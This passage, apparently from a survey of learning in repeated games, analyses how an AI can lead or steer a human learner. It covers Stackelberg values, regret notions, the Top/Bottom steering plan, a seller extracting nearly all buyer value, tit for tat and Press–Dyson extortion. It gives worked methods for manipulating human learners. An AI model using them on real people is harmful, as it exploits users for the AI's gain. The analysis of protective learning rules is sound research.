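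The shortfall from V is roughly proportional to the square root of the human's regret per round. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, obtain the same rate for a wider class of problems, including contract design, when the leader knows only the bound on the learner's regret. They explain that a learner whose regret averages r per round can choose actions that are worse for itself by √r in a √r share of the rounds, and the leader may lose a lot in each of those rounds. They also construct a case in which no leader strategy beats this rate. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove that the rate is essentially the best possible for games like the ones here.

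A steady AI's moves don't depend on the human's, so the human's external regret and policy regret are equal, and it no longer matters which one the human learns from. For example, if the AI always hunts stag, a person who works out how well they would have done by hunting stag will reach the same conclusion as a person who hunts stag for a month to see.

A no-swap-regret learner never lets the AI average more than V in the long run, so steady play is the AI's best reply, as Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note. Against some other learners, the AI can do better by changing its play over time.

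### What the AI has to know about the human's payoffs

The AI doesn't need the human's exact payoffs. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the human's best responses stay the same if all their payoffs against one of the AI's actions rise by the same amount, or if all their payoffs double. In Schipper's game, the AI needs only the ratio between the human's gain from playing column a against row c and their loss from playing it against row b.

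An error in that ratio can substantially reduce the AI's payoff. Suppose the human gets 6.2 from column a against row c, but the AI believes the human gets 7. The AI is still right that the human prefers column a against row c and column b against row b, but the human prefers column a overall only if the AI plays row b less than a sixth of the time. If the AI plays row b 35 per cent of the time, as in the 10,000-round game above, the human will settle on column b. The AI will then average 10.4, less than the 13 it would have got by not trying to lead. A wider margin protects the AI against small errors but slightly lowers its payoff when its estimate is right. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if the AI doesn't know the payoffs, no method of learning them works against every no-regret learner.

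Even perfect knowledge doesn't help if the action the AI wants the human to take is weakly dominated. If the stag hunt is changed so that a shared stag is worth only 3 to the human, the same as a hare, but still 4 to the AI, V is still 4 because the definition breaks the human's ties in the AI's favour. But hunting hare gives the human 3 whatever the AI does, and hunting stag never gives more. A human who always hunts hare therefore has no regret, and an AI that keeps hunting stag against them gets nothing. Step 1 of the proof fails because there is no x′ to mix in. If the AI ever hunts hare, stag becomes strictly worse for the human.

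Payoffs drawn at random have ties like this with probability zero, but people who set rewards in round numbers could easily create one. A designer who noticed the tie could remove it by making the shared stag worth slightly more to the human.

### Two learners at once

The guarantee also depends on there being only one learner. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives two counterexamples in which a leader faces two learners. In the paper, a human leads two algorithms, but the mathematics is the same if an AI leads two people.

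Suppose two technicians label the samples, and each earns 1 a day if their labels match and 0 otherwise. The AI only uses the samples. It has one action, so it always plays the same way.

| First technician | Second technician | AI's payoff, example 1 | AI's payoff, example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| date | date | 0 | 0 |
| date | project | 0 | 1 |
| project | date | −1 | −1 |
| project | project | 1 | 0 |

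With several followers, the Stackelberg value is defined by assuming that they play a Nash equilibrium among themselves once they know the leader's strategy. In example 1, the AI's best equilibrium is the one where both technicians use project labels, so V is 1. But if both technicians happen to start with date labels, they will keep using them. They match every day and have no regret, and the AI earns 0.

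The AI can average less than V even if V is defined by the technicians' worst equilibrium for the AI, instead of the one best for the AI, as it is here. In Example 2, every Nash equilibrium between the technicians gives the AI 0, so V is 0 under either definition. D'Andrea constructs two learning rules that lead the technicians through a three-day cycle: both use date, then both use project, then the first uses project while the second uses date. Each technician earns 1 on two days out of three and would have earned no more by using either label throughout, while the AI averages −1/3.

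The technicians' record in example 2 is a correlated equilibrium, as if a mediator had told each of them what to do every morning. D'Andrea therefore replaces V with a lower value, which is the most the AI can get by choosing a mixture if the learners always respond with the correlated equilibrium that is worst for the AI. If all the learners have no swap regret, the AI can earn at least almost this much per round in a long enough game. If they have no external regret but may have swap regret, the worst case must also include coarse correlated equilibria, which can lower the guarantee further.

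The weaker guarantee is only 0 in example 1 and −1/3 in example 2, which is exactly what the AI received. The AI couldn't influence the technicians because they also cared about each other's labels. If each technician cared only about matching the AI, each would be playing a separate two-player game with it, and a steady AI could lead both.

### What the transition costs

A guarantee about long-run averages can hold even if the AI loses many points in the early rounds. The AI loses more if the human has already learned to do something else. Suppose the AI and the human have hunted hare for n rounds before the AI starts hunting stag. In those n rounds, stag would have earned the human 3n fewer points than hare did. After the AI switches, each round in which the human still hunts hare narrows this gap by only 1 point. A human whose regret never exceeds R can therefore keep hunting hare for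 3n + R rounds.

For a fictitious player, the delay is within one round of 3n. The AI gives up 3 points in each of these rounds, or about 9n points. Once the human hunts stag, the AI gains 1 point a round compared with hare, so it needs about 9n more rounds to recover its loss. Leading raises the AI's total score only if more than about 12n rounds remain. If the pair hunts once a day and has hunted hare for a year, the AI would need twelve more years to break even.

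Fictitious play learns to best-respond to a steady opponent, even though it isn't a no-regret rule against every opponent, so the AI can still lead a person who learns this way. Leading takes far fewer rounds if the AI starts before the person has formed a habit. An AI that hunts stag from the first round avoids the 3n rounds of waiting.

Leading involves smaller losses in the lab, where the AI breaks even after about n days with the original payoffs and about 4n days when the technician prefers date labels.

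The human's memory matters even more than the payoffs. The table shows the stag hunt after 100 rounds of hare, with four humans who differ only in how much of the AI's record they consider.

| What the human best-responds to | Rounds of stag before they switch | Points the AI gives up | Rounds the AI needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last round | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| The last 8 rounds | 7 | 21 | 28 |
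| All rounds, each counting 10% less than the next | 14 | 42 | 56 |
| All rounds equally | about 300 | about 900 | about 1,200 |

The bottom row is the only one where the loss would keep growing if the pair had hunted hare for longer. An AI that can't tell which of these people it is facing could start hunting stag and check whether the person switches within 14 rounds. If not, it will have lost 42 points, and waiting might lose it hundreds more.

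*Responding to Promises* (Hebbar, 2024) studies memory in a different model. In each round, a leader announces a commitment to followers whose types it doesn't know. The followers respond to a combination of the leader's past commitments, usually choosing the better action but sometimes making mistakes. The bound on the leader's total regret grows with √(BT), where B is the length of the followers' memory and T is the number of rounds, so a memory four times as long doubles the bound.

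The size of the AI's margin affects the transition too. Suppose the pair in Schipper's game has played the Nash equilibrium for n rounds, and the human is a fictitious player. If the AI changes to its careful mixture, with row b 49 per cent of the time, column a gains only 0.02 points a round on column b. The human then first switches after about 50n rounds on average, and until then the AI averages about 11 instead of 13. If the AI plays only row c, the human switches after about n rounds. The AI does better if it starts with a large margin and reduces it once column a has built up a lead.

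### Leading a teammate with a short memory

When the human remembers only a few rounds, the AI can plan the whole transition move by move. Stone and colleagues studied this for two software agents with identical payoffs. Agent B best-responds to the mixture of moves Agent A made in the last m rounds. Agent A looks for the sequence of moves that reaches the best joint action with the smallest total loss, where the loss in each round is the highest payoff in the table minus the payoff the pair receives.

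In the paper's example, where the pair moves from 25 points a round to 40, Agent A gives up the fewest points by going through a1 if B remembers only one round. If B remembers three rounds, A does better to switch straight to a2. It has to play a2 twice before B responds with b2, which gives up 80 points. The gradual route gives up 81, because A has to play a1 twice to move B to b1, then a2 three times to move B to b2. (The paper's total for the gradual route is ten points too high because it miscounts the starting round, but the direct route is better either way.) A longer memory makes A give up more points at each intermediate step, since A has to repeat each move until B responds.

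Finding the best route is easy when B remembers only one round. B's next move then depends only on A's latest one, so A can shorten any route that repeats an action by cutting out the steps between the repeats. The route therefore never needs more steps than the number of actions available to the player with fewer, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of actions.

When B remembers more rounds, A has to keep track of every possible recent history. The problem becomes NP-hard, which means there is no known method that solves all large cases quickly. In 30 seconds on a laptop of the time, Stone and colleagues' program could solve games with 60 actions per player when B remembered one round, but only 9 when B remembered three, and 4 when B remembered five. Routes also grow longer. In some games where each player has d actions and B remembers m rounds, the route that loses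 the least payoff takes (d − 1)m + 1 steps, and Stone and colleagues conjecture that it never takes more.

Reaching the best joint action once may not be enough either. In one of their examples, a teammate chooses the right reply while its memory still holds a mix of A's moves, then switches to a worse one when the older moves drop out. The AI therefore has to check that the human will keep choosing the right reply as the AI repeats its action.

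Planning the route matters in ordinary games as well as constructed ones. Stone and colleagues generated 1,000 random payoff tables for a teammate who remembers one round. When each player had three actions, 44 of the tables had at least one starting point from which switching straight to the best action was not the route that lost the least payoff. With ten actions, 928 did. Most of these needed only one intermediate action.

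They also let B choose at random some of the time, which is closer to how a person behaves. This can change which joint action A should aim for, as well as the steps A takes to get there. In one table with four actions for each player, the best joint action pays 100. If B moves at random 40 per cent of the time, A should aim for a joint action that pays 99, because A's action in that pair earns more when B makes a mistake. Similarly, in the stag hunt, if the human still hunts hare in more than a quarter of the rounds after switching to stag, the AI averages less than 3 by hunting stag and would do better with hare.

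### What the human gains when both want the same outcome

When the two players have identical payoffs, the human shares every loss while the AI is leading and every gain afterwards. In Stone and colleagues' example, if the follower remembers three rounds, the pair loses 50 points compared with staying at 25 a round, and needs four rounds at 40 to recover them. If the game ends before then, both players are worse off. An AI that correctly estimates how many rounds remain, and leads only when this raises its own total, will therefore raise the human's total too.

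In the stag hunt, only the AI loses points during the transition, so the human is no worse off if the game ends halfway through it. With a human who learns by fictitious play, the AI breaks even after 12n rounds, by which time the human has gained 9n points.

An AI that counts only its own points will therefore lead too rarely. After n rounds of hare, the AI loses 9n points during the transition to stag. The pair then gains 2 points a round, so their combined total breaks even after about 7.5n rounds. If there are 1,000 rounds left after 100 rounds of hare, the AI loses about 200 points by leading and the human gains about 700. A self-interested AI would keep hunting hare, whereas one that weighted the human's points equally would hunt stag.

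These totals include only the payoffs in the table. A technician who finds the labels mismatched for weeks may conclude that the AI is faulty and stop paying attention to its moves. The technician would then no longer learn from those moves, so a steady strategy could not influence what the technician does.

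## Steering that exploits how the human learns

An AI that plays the same mixed strategy in every round earns about V, its Stackelberg value. Against a mean-based learner, who mostly picks the action with the highest total past payoff, an AI can sometimes earn much more by playing one strategy early and another later.

### Top first, then Bottom

Deng and colleagues show this with a game in which the AI has two actions and the human has three.

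| | Human: Left | Human: Mid | Human: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI: Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **AI: Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The AI would like to play Bottom while the human plays Right, but the human's best response to Bottom is Mid. If the AI plays Bottom with probability p, Right is a best response only when p is between 1/11 and 1/2, and the AI then earns 4p − 2, which is at most 0. If p is above 1/2, the human plays Mid and the AI gets −2. The AI can also earn 0 by always playing Top, since the human replies with Left, so V is 0.

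Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the human uses fictitious play, which always picks the action that would have earned the most so far, breaking ties in the AI's favor. The AI plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the other 500. The table shows the running total for each human action.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Human's next action | AI's earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
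| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right | 400 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – | 900 |

The human plays Left for 550 rounds and Right for the last 450. The AI averages 0.9 a round, although no fixed mixture could have earned it more than 0. If the 0.1 in the table were smaller, the human would switch to Right sooner and the AI's average would approach 1.

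The AI needs the Top rounds because each one lowers Mid's total by 1, while each Bottom round raises it by 1. With an even mixture, the human plays Right throughout, so the AI loses 2 in every Top round and gains 2 in every Bottom round. If the AI plays Top first, the human plays Left during those rounds and the AI loses nothing in them.

The same plan works against every mean-based learner, including one who uses multiplicative weights. Such a learner mostly stops playing an action once it falls more than γT behind another. In the original game, the small payoff is √γ instead of 0.1, so Left's lead over Right passes γT after √γ·T rounds. This is a fraction √γ of the game, which shrinks to zero as γ does.

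The AI has to know roughly when the game will end. If it kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, Mid would take the lead and the AI would lose 2 a round. Bringing the human back to Left would then take 4,500 rounds of Top, with the AI losing 2 in each, because Left would be 450 points behind and would gain only 0.1 per round.

### What the human misses

The human earns 50 points in the first half, loses them in the next 50 rounds, and earns nothing after that. No single action would have earned more than their total of 0, so they have no external regret. They have no policy regret towards single actions either, because the AI fixes its plan in advance and doesn't react to them.

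Yet in each of the last 450 rounds, the human could have earned 1 point by playing Mid instead of Right. Mid's total was low only because of the rounds in which the AI played Top, when the human was playing Left anyway. Swap regret is calculated separately for the rounds in which the human played Right, so it includes those 450 missed points. A no-swap-regret learner would have to play Mid in nearly all of those rounds, and the AI would lose 2 points each time.

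The human also gets 0 when the AI uses the even mixture, so steering doesn't leave them worse off than that commitment would. But they lose the chance to profit from the AI's predictable play.

### When the AI cannot beat its Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues prove that in a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number C, steering a no-regret learner gains the AI nothing per round in the long run. Let x̄ be the AI's average play over the whole game. Per round, the human earns at least as much as the best single action would have earned against x̄, minus a shrinking amount of regret. The AI gets the rest of C, so apart from that regret, it earns at most what it would get if it played x̄ and the human chose the reply that was worst for the AI. This can't exceed the AI's maximin payoff, which equals V in a constant-sum game.

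Suppose an AI playing matching pennies plans to switch actions halfway through 1,000 rounds. If it shows heads for the first 500, the human learns to show tails and wins nearly all of them. When the AI switches to tails, a human with a long memory is slow to change, so the AI wins nearly all of the last 500 rounds but only recovers what it lost in the first half.

A human with no swap regret also limits the AI to V in any game. If an action b is a best response to the AI's average play in the rounds where the human played b, then the AI averaged at most V in those rounds, because V is by definition the most it can earn from any mixture and a best response to it. If b isn't a best response, the human would have gained by replacing it in those rounds, and a no-swap-regret learner can make such mistakes in only a vanishing share of rounds. In the example, the AI played only Bottom in the rounds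 where the human played Right, and Right is not a best response to Bottom.

The cap also holds for every no-regret learner with only two actions, because with two actions, no external regret implies no swap regret. In the stag hunt, the battle of the sexes or Schipper's game, an AI facing a no-regret human therefore can't do better in the long run than it could by playing a fixed mixture of actions. All these limits apply even if the AI adapts to the human's moves during the game.

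### Steering as a path

A mean-based learner's next move depends mainly on their running totals, so Deng and colleagues treat steering as moving a point through the space of those totals. Only the differences between totals matter, so in the example the point's two coordinates are Left's lead over Right and Mid's lead over Right. Each round of Top moves the point by (0.1, −1), and each round of Bottom moves it by (−1, 1). The human plays Right while both leads are negative, and otherwise plays whichever of Left and Mid has the larger lead.

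The AI's plan moves the point from (0, 0) to (50, −500), then through (0, −450) to (−450, 0). A steady mixture moves it in a straight line from the origin. That line never leaves the region it starts in, so the human keeps playing the same action. V is the most the AI can earn on a straight path, and steering can earn more because its path bends.

More generally, suppose the AI plays mixture x_i for a share t_i of the game. With N human actions, the point moves according to

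P_i = P_{i−1} + t_i · (u_H(x_i, b_1), …, u_H(x_i, b_N)),

where u_H is the human's payoff. If each phase stays within one region, where the human plays b(i), the AI averages Σ t_i · u_AI(x_i, b(i)). Deng and colleagues prove that the highest possible value of this sum, U*, is what an AI with a plan fixed in advance can come arbitrarily close to against every mean-based learner. No such plan can guarantee more against all of them.

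Some simplifications narrow the search. The AI can merge consecutive phases in the same region into one phase that plays their average mixture. In the example, it could play Top 10/11 of the time for the first 550 rounds and earn the same payoff. The regions are cones, so doubling the length of every phase leaves the average payoff unchanged, and a profitable loop can repeat. Deng and colleagues conjecture that the best plan is either a path of at most N phases from the origin or a repeating loop of at most N phases, possibly growing each time. They leave open whether any procedure can always find U*, even slowly.

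A looser ceiling can be computed quickly with a linear program. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli study the most the AI could earn against any no-regret learner. This is the highest average payoff the AI can get from a probability distribution over pairs of actions that leaves the human with no external regret. This constraint is the human's half of the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium. In the example, the best distribution puts 10/21 on Top with Left and 11/21 on Bottom with Right. The AI then averages 22/21, or about 1.05, while the human averages 1/21, the same as they would get from always playing Mid. If the constraint rules out swap regret instead of external regret, the ceiling is V.

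To reach the ceiling, the AI needs an unusual learner, such as the one Brown and colleagues construct, which follows a prearranged schedule with the AI and switches to ordinary no-regret learning if the AI departs from the schedule too often. They also find games where the ceiling is above V but the AI can't beat V against any mean-based no-regret learner. The ceiling in these games depends on the human playing dominated actions, which a mean-based learner almost never does.

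### How hard it is to find the best plan

The 2×3 game is small enough to solve by hand, but the search becomes much harder in large games. The hardness results all assume that P ≠ NP, the widely held belief that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. They also assume that the AI knows both payoff tables and the human's exact learning rule, so the difficulty is purely computational.

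*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) considers a human who uses fictitious play and an AI restricted to pure actions. It proves that no algorithm can come within a share ε of the best possible total in time polynomial in the size of the game, its length and 1/ε. Such an algorithm would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a route through a network can visit every node exactly once and return to the start. But the proof only shows that it is hard to tell a best total of T from one of T − 1 or less, so an efficient AI might still lose just a point or so over the whole game. The result also doesn't cover humans who use no-regret rules, since fictitious play isn't one.

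*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) removed both limitations. Against a human who uses multiplicative weights, every polynomial-time AI falls short of the best plan by at least cT points in some games, for some constant c > 0. The loss per round therefore doesn't shrink to zero as the game gets longer. This holds even if the number of actions grows only as a tiny power of T, and even if the human changes their behaviour very slowly. The proof uses a version of the travelling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2.

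Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend the result to every deterministic mean-based rule whose threshold shrinks fast enough. The task is still hard even though their AI may use a mixture in every round and has to match only the best sequence of pure actions. As in the Top/Bottom game, the AI builds up the total of one human action and then profits while that total falls. Here it can do this with many actions, but some of them conflict. If it builds up two that conflict, the human may switch to an "alarm" action that gives the AI a payoff of zero. To plan well, the AI must therefore find a large set of actions without conflicts, which is a well-known hard problem.

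Zero-sum games remain easy because the AI can best-respond in each round to the mixture the human is about to play. It then earns at least the value of the game every round, and the human's regret limits how much more any plan could earn. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis conclude that the total payoff from this short-sighted play falls short of the best possible plan's by at most the human's total regret.

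In a zero-sum game, the AI can still gain slightly more than the game's value. Assos and colleagues show that its best strategy against a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights is a constant mixture of actions. This adds at most ln(m)/η points to the AI's total, where m is the number of human actions and η is the human's learning rate. With three actions and a learning rate of 0.1, that is at most about 11 points over the whole game. When play is in separate rounds, alternating between two mixtures can add further points in many games, in proportion to ηT, where T is the number of rounds. Both gains shrink toward zero per round if the human uses a suitably smaller learning rate in longer games.

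Worst-case hardness rules out a single fast method that finds a nearly optimal plan in every game, but it implies little about any particular game, especially a small one. The hard games have many actions and precisely tuned payoffs, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open how much random variation in the payoffs would be compatible with the result. The loss they prove is also small, at most 1/48 of a point per round when the AI's payoffs lie between 0 and 1. An AI could fall short of the best plan's earnings by much more than that and still earn far more than V at the human's expense. So the results give people very little protection. In auctions, for instance, researchers have found efficient plans that take almost everything.

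### The seller who takes nearly everything

Braverman and colleagues studied a seller who offers an item in every round to a buyer whose value for it varies. If the buyer is mean-based, the seller can collect almost all of that value as revenue.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, an AI offers a buyer one item a day for 100 days. Each item is equally likely to be worth 1 or 2 to the buyer, and only the buyer knows which. A fixed price of 1 sells every day and brings in 100, leaving the buyer an expected surplus of 50. A fixed price of 2 sells on half the days on average, so it also brings in an expected 100, and no other fixed price brings in more.

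Suppose instead that the AI gives the item away for 80 days and then charges 10. Each day, the buyer decides by adding up what buying would have earned so far at that day's value. If the item is worth 2, the total is 160 after the free days and then falls by 8 a day, so the buyer keeps buying until day 100. If it is worth 1, the total is 80 after the free days and then falls by 9 a day, so the buyer stops after day 89. On average, the AI collects 145 of the 150 points the items are worth, and the buyer loses half a point, compared with gaining 50 at the fixed price of 1.

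Few people would pay 10 for something worth 2 because it used to be free, so this is partly evidence against taking mean-based learning as a literal description of people. The danger is more realistic for software that bids on someone's behalf. A gentler version, in which the item is free for 50 days and then costs 4, still earns the AI an expected 134.

The buyer has only two actions each day, but the cap for two actions doesn't apply because the buyer's choice depends on a value that the seller can't see. A complete plan specifies an action for each value, so there are four plans. From day 90 on, the buyer's plan is to buy only when the item is worth 2, and never buying would have been better. Checking each value separately doesn't reveal this, because the early gains from buying on high-value days exactly offset the later losses, leaving no swap regret on those days. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis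 cite work by Mansour and colleagues that adapts swap regret to players with this kind of private information.

Braverman and colleagues also construct a no-regret rule that protects the buyer. It requires that, with each value, the buyer does about as well as they would have by acting as they do with any lower value. In the example, a buyer who copied their low-value behaviour on high-value days would have stopped after day 89 and saved an expected 44 points. If a buyer meets this requirement, the seller's average revenue per round can exceed that of the best fixed price only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

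### Which rules protect the person who uses them

A person choosing a learning rule usually doesn't know what the AI wants. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) studies which rules make sense in that case, assuming the AI knows the rule and plays whatever serves it best in response. One rule Pareto-dominates another if its user does at least as well in the long run whatever the AI's payoffs are, and does better by a constant amount per round for at least one set of AI payoffs. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule dominates it.

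In some games, another rule dominates multiplicative weights and its close relatives even though they have no external regret, so their users could switch without any risk of doing worse. No rule dominates a no-swap-regret rule.

The proof replaces each rule with its "menu", the set of long-run frequencies of action pairs that an AI can produce against that rule. All no-swap-regret rules have the same menu, so an AI that plans ahead gains nothing in the long run from knowing which one the person uses. The menu of every other no-regret rule contains this shared menu, so a person who uses one of those rules gives the AI all the same options and possibly more.

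Some of these options are harmful. Suppose an extra option leaves the human with the lowest payoff that the AI could ever hold them to. Removing it can't hurt the human, because an AI that would have chosen it must now choose something that gives them at least as much. The steering plan in the Top/Bottom game is an option of this kind. It holds the human to 0, which is also the least a no-swap-regret learner can end up with, but it does so through outcomes that such a learner would never allow. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that a no-regret rule is Pareto-optimal exactly when it adds no new options at this minimum. (The theorem covers menus with finitely many corners.)

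Other extra options can help both sides. The outcome at Brown and colleagues' ceiling gives the AI 1.05 and the human 0.05, while the even mixture gives both 0. A no-swap-regret learner rules out the first outcome, since the human plays Right against Bottom. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite similar cases in contract design, where employer and worker both gain if the worker learns in a way the employer can manipulate. There are therefore infinitely many Pareto-optimal menus, and none is best against every AI.

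A person who has some idea of the AI's payoffs can do better by choosing their learning rule deliberately. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show how to compute the best no-regret rule when the AI's possible payoffs and their probabilities are known. The rule in effect offers each type of AI a particular outcome, and falls back on no-swap-regret learning if the AI does anything else. Computing it takes polynomial time, unlike the AI's problem of planning against a given rule.

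Having no swap regret protects a person only from an AI that tries to earn more than V. In Schipper's game, two no-swap-regret learners end up at the Nash equilibrium, but the AI can still raise its own payoff and lower the human's by committing to its half-and-half mixture. Such an incentive to lead is common. Brown and colleagues prove that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium, at least one of two no-swap-regret learners would earn more by switching to its Stackelberg strategy.

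Forgetting can also protect people without any calculation on their part. In the Top/Bottom game, a person who best-responds to the last round moves to Mid one round after the AI switches to Bottom. This person earns 548 points, while one who never forgets earns 0, and the AI loses 998. A person who gives each round 10 per cent less weight than the one after it plays Right for only six rounds before moving to Mid, so the AI gains 12 points from them instead of 900. But an AI that could predict these people's moves could still cause them large regret in other games.

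## Leading with a rule for responding to the human

An AI could choose a steady mixture of actions, or a plan like Top first and then Bottom, before the game begins and follow it without watching the human. It can also commit to a rule that makes its action depend on the human's. Such a rule can reach outcomes that no fixed strategy can, but only with some kinds of learner.

### What a rule can reach

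In Schipper's game, the AI's favourite outcome is row b with column a, which gives it 16 and the human 12. No fixed strategy produces this outcome, because the human prefers column b if the AI always plays row b. The AI's best mixture gives it 15.5 and the human 9.5. If the AI could see the human's column before choosing a row, it could commit to answering column a with row b and column b with row c. The human would then get 12 from column a and 6 from column b, and would choose column a. Both players would do better than with the mixture, because the AI would threaten row c but never have to play it.

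Control theorists call this a reverse Stackelberg game. Chasnov and colleagues trace the idea to a 1982 paper by Ho and colleagues, and used a rule of this kind to move people toward their machine's preferred point. Write (a\*, b\*) for the pair of actions that the AI likes best. In the version set out in *Incentive Design and Utility Learning via Energy Disaggregation* (2013), the AI looks for a rule γ, which turns each human action into an AI action, such that

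u_H(γ(b), b) is highest at b = b\*, and γ(b\*) = a\*.

Such a rule doesn't always exist. Take the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that researchers use most often.

| | Human: cooperate | Human: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **AI: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **AI: defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The AI would most like to defect while the human cooperates, but that gives the human 0, and they can always get at least 1 by defecting. A rule therefore has to give the human more than 1 for cooperating. If the AI copies the human's choice, the human gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so both cooperate and earn 3. A greedier AI could defect whenever the human defects, but cooperate only 40 per cent of the time when the human cooperates. The human would still cooperate, because that gives them an average of 1.2 instead of 1, and the AI would average 4.2. As the 40 per cent falls towards a third,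 the AI's average payoff approaches 13/3, or about 4.33. With a fixed strategy the AI can't average more than 1, because the human defects against any mixture of cooperation and defection.

When both players choose at the same time, the AI can respond only to earlier rounds. An AI playing tit for tat therefore rewards cooperation in the next round, and the human has to connect the reward with the earlier move that earned it.

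### Why a no-regret human defects against tit for tat

A human with no external regret doesn't make that connection. Suppose they cooperate in k of the T rounds. If they had defected in those rounds, against the same AI moves, they would have earned 2 more each time the AI cooperated and 1 more each time it defected. So

external regret ≥ 2 × (rounds when both cooperated) + 1 × (rounds when only the human cooperated) ≥ k.

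If the human's expected regret is at most R(T), they cooperate in at most R(T) rounds on average. If R(T) is √T points, for example, they cooperate in at most 100 of 10,000 rounds on average, and the share approaches zero as the game gets longer. Tit for tat then also defects in nearly every round, and both players average close to 1 point per round. This bound holds whatever rule the AI follows, so a more sophisticated rule would not make the human cooperate more often than this.

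Arora, Dinitz and Marinov (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that in some settings any sequence of play with low external regret has high policy regret, and vice versa. This happens against tit for tat, where a no-regret human has a policy regret of about 2 points a round, while one who always cooperates has no policy regret towards either fixed action but an external regret of 2 points a round. They also show that the conflict disappears if the other player uses a suitable learning algorithm. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that this result relies on an opponent whose play hardly depends on recent rounds, unlike tit for tat, which always copies the human's last move.

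The prisoner's dilemma is an extreme case because cooperation is a dominated action. In Schipper's game, a no-regret human may well play column a much of the time. But the human has only two actions, so the AI still can't average more than its Stackelberg value of 15.5, and a rule can easily do worse than the steady mixture. Suppose the AI answers the human's previous column as described above, and the human is a fictitious player who breaks ties in favour of column a. Play settles into a six-round cycle in which the AI averages 13, no more than in the Nash equilibrium, and the human averages about 9.3, much less than in the equilibrium.

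### A human who compares long stretches

Suppose the human alternates between cooperating for n rounds and defecting for n rounds, and compares the two average payoffs. Against tit for tat, the human scores 0 in the first round of each stretch of cooperation, because the AI is copying the last defection, and 3 in each of the other n − 1 rounds. In each stretch of defection, the human scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others.

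| Length of each stretch | Average while cooperating | Average while defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0 | 5 |
| 3 rounds | 2 | 2.33 |
| 4 rounds | 2.25 | 2 |
| 10 rounds | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 30 rounds | 2.9 | 1.13 |

Cooperation yields the higher payoff once the stretches last at least four rounds. In Schipper's game, where the delayed rule punishes column b, three rounds are enough. A human who learns this way settles on column a and gives the AI its payoff of 16.

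The human doesn't have to use pure stretches, but they do have to compare whole periods instead of single rounds. Suppose they cooperate at random with probability x in every round. Tit for tat then also cooperates with probability x. The rounds in which the human cooperates pay them 3x on average, and the rounds in which they defect pay 1 + 4x. Defection looks better at every x, and someone who compares rounds will do it more and more. But the human's overall average is

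x · 3x + (1 − x)(1 + 4x) = 1 + 3x − x²,

which rises from 1 to 3 as x goes from 0 to 1. A person who notices that they earned 2.25 a round in a month when they cooperated half the time, and 2.76 in a month when they cooperated 80 per cent of the time, will learn to cooperate.

Both people use only their own earnings, so a human who never sees the AI's moves may learn either lesson.

### Extortion

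A human who learns from long-run averages can reach 3 points a round against tit for tat, but learning this way also exposes them to less generous rules. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) presents rules that force an unequal division of the gains from cooperation, and the AI needs to remember only the last round to use them. The table shows a rule with an extortion factor of 3. In the last column, the surplus is a player's payoff minus the 1 point that mutual defection gives.

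| Last round: AI, human | AI cooperates next with probability | AI's surplus | Human's surplus | AI's surplus minus 3 × human's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 11/13 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| cooperate, defect | 1/2 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| defect, cooperate | 7/26 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson derive the rule by making a determinant equal zero, so they call it a zero-determinant strategy. There is also a shorter way to see why it works. Count cooperation by the AI as 1 and defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, the AI's expected move falls from 1 to 11/13, a drop of 4/26. After a round in which only the human cooperated, it rises from 0 to 7/26. In every row, the change is exactly 1/26 of the number in the last column. Over the whole game, these changes can't add up to more than 1 or less than −1, because the AI's move always lies between 0 and 1.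 The expected total of the last column therefore stays within 26 points of zero, however long the game lasts and whatever the human does. In the long run,

AI's average − 1 = 3 × (human's average − 1).

The human controls the size of the two surpluses but not their ratio. If the human always defects, both players average 1. If the human always cooperates, the AI cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and the averages are 3.73 for the AI and 1.91 for the human. These are the highest averages either can get under this rule, so a human who only wants to raise their own average also maximizes the AI's. A factor of 1 can produce tit for tat, which gives each player 3 when the human always cooperates. As the factor grows, the AI's best payoff approaches the 13/3 that a rule could secure by seeing the human's move first, while the human's payoff approaches 1, which leaves them almost no reason to cooperate.

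The ratio holds against any human, but the AI gets the large payoff only if the human adjusts their play to raise their own average score. Press and Dyson call someone who does this without thinking about the AI's score or strategy an "evolutionary" player. Suppose both have been defecting, and the human cooperates once before going back to defection. The human immediately loses 1 point. With probability 7/26 the AI then starts cooperating, and it continues for two rounds on average, each worth 4 extra points to the human. The expected reward is about 2.2 points, which leaves the human about 1.2 points ahead, so an evolutionary player will cooperate more often. External regret includes only the lost point, so a no-regret human goes back to defecting and the AI averages only about 1.

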